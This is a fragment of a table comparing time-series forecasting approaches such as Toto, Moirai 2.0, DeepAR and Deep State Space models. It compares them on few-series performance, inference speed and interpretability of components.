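| Few series | Toto 1.0 forecasts new series without training, about as well as Moirai 2.0 | Best supported: pretrained quantile models lead on unfamiliar datasets | Good with short histories of hundreds of series; untested with few series |
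| Speed | One pass if direct; DeepAR needs one pass per step for every path | One pass for the whole horizon, up to about 768 steps in Toto 2.0 | Deep State Space runs its network once for all paths; untested against direct quantile models |
| Readable components | None beyond the distribution's own parameters | None | Level, trend and season are visible, but not the network's reasons; value to users untested |
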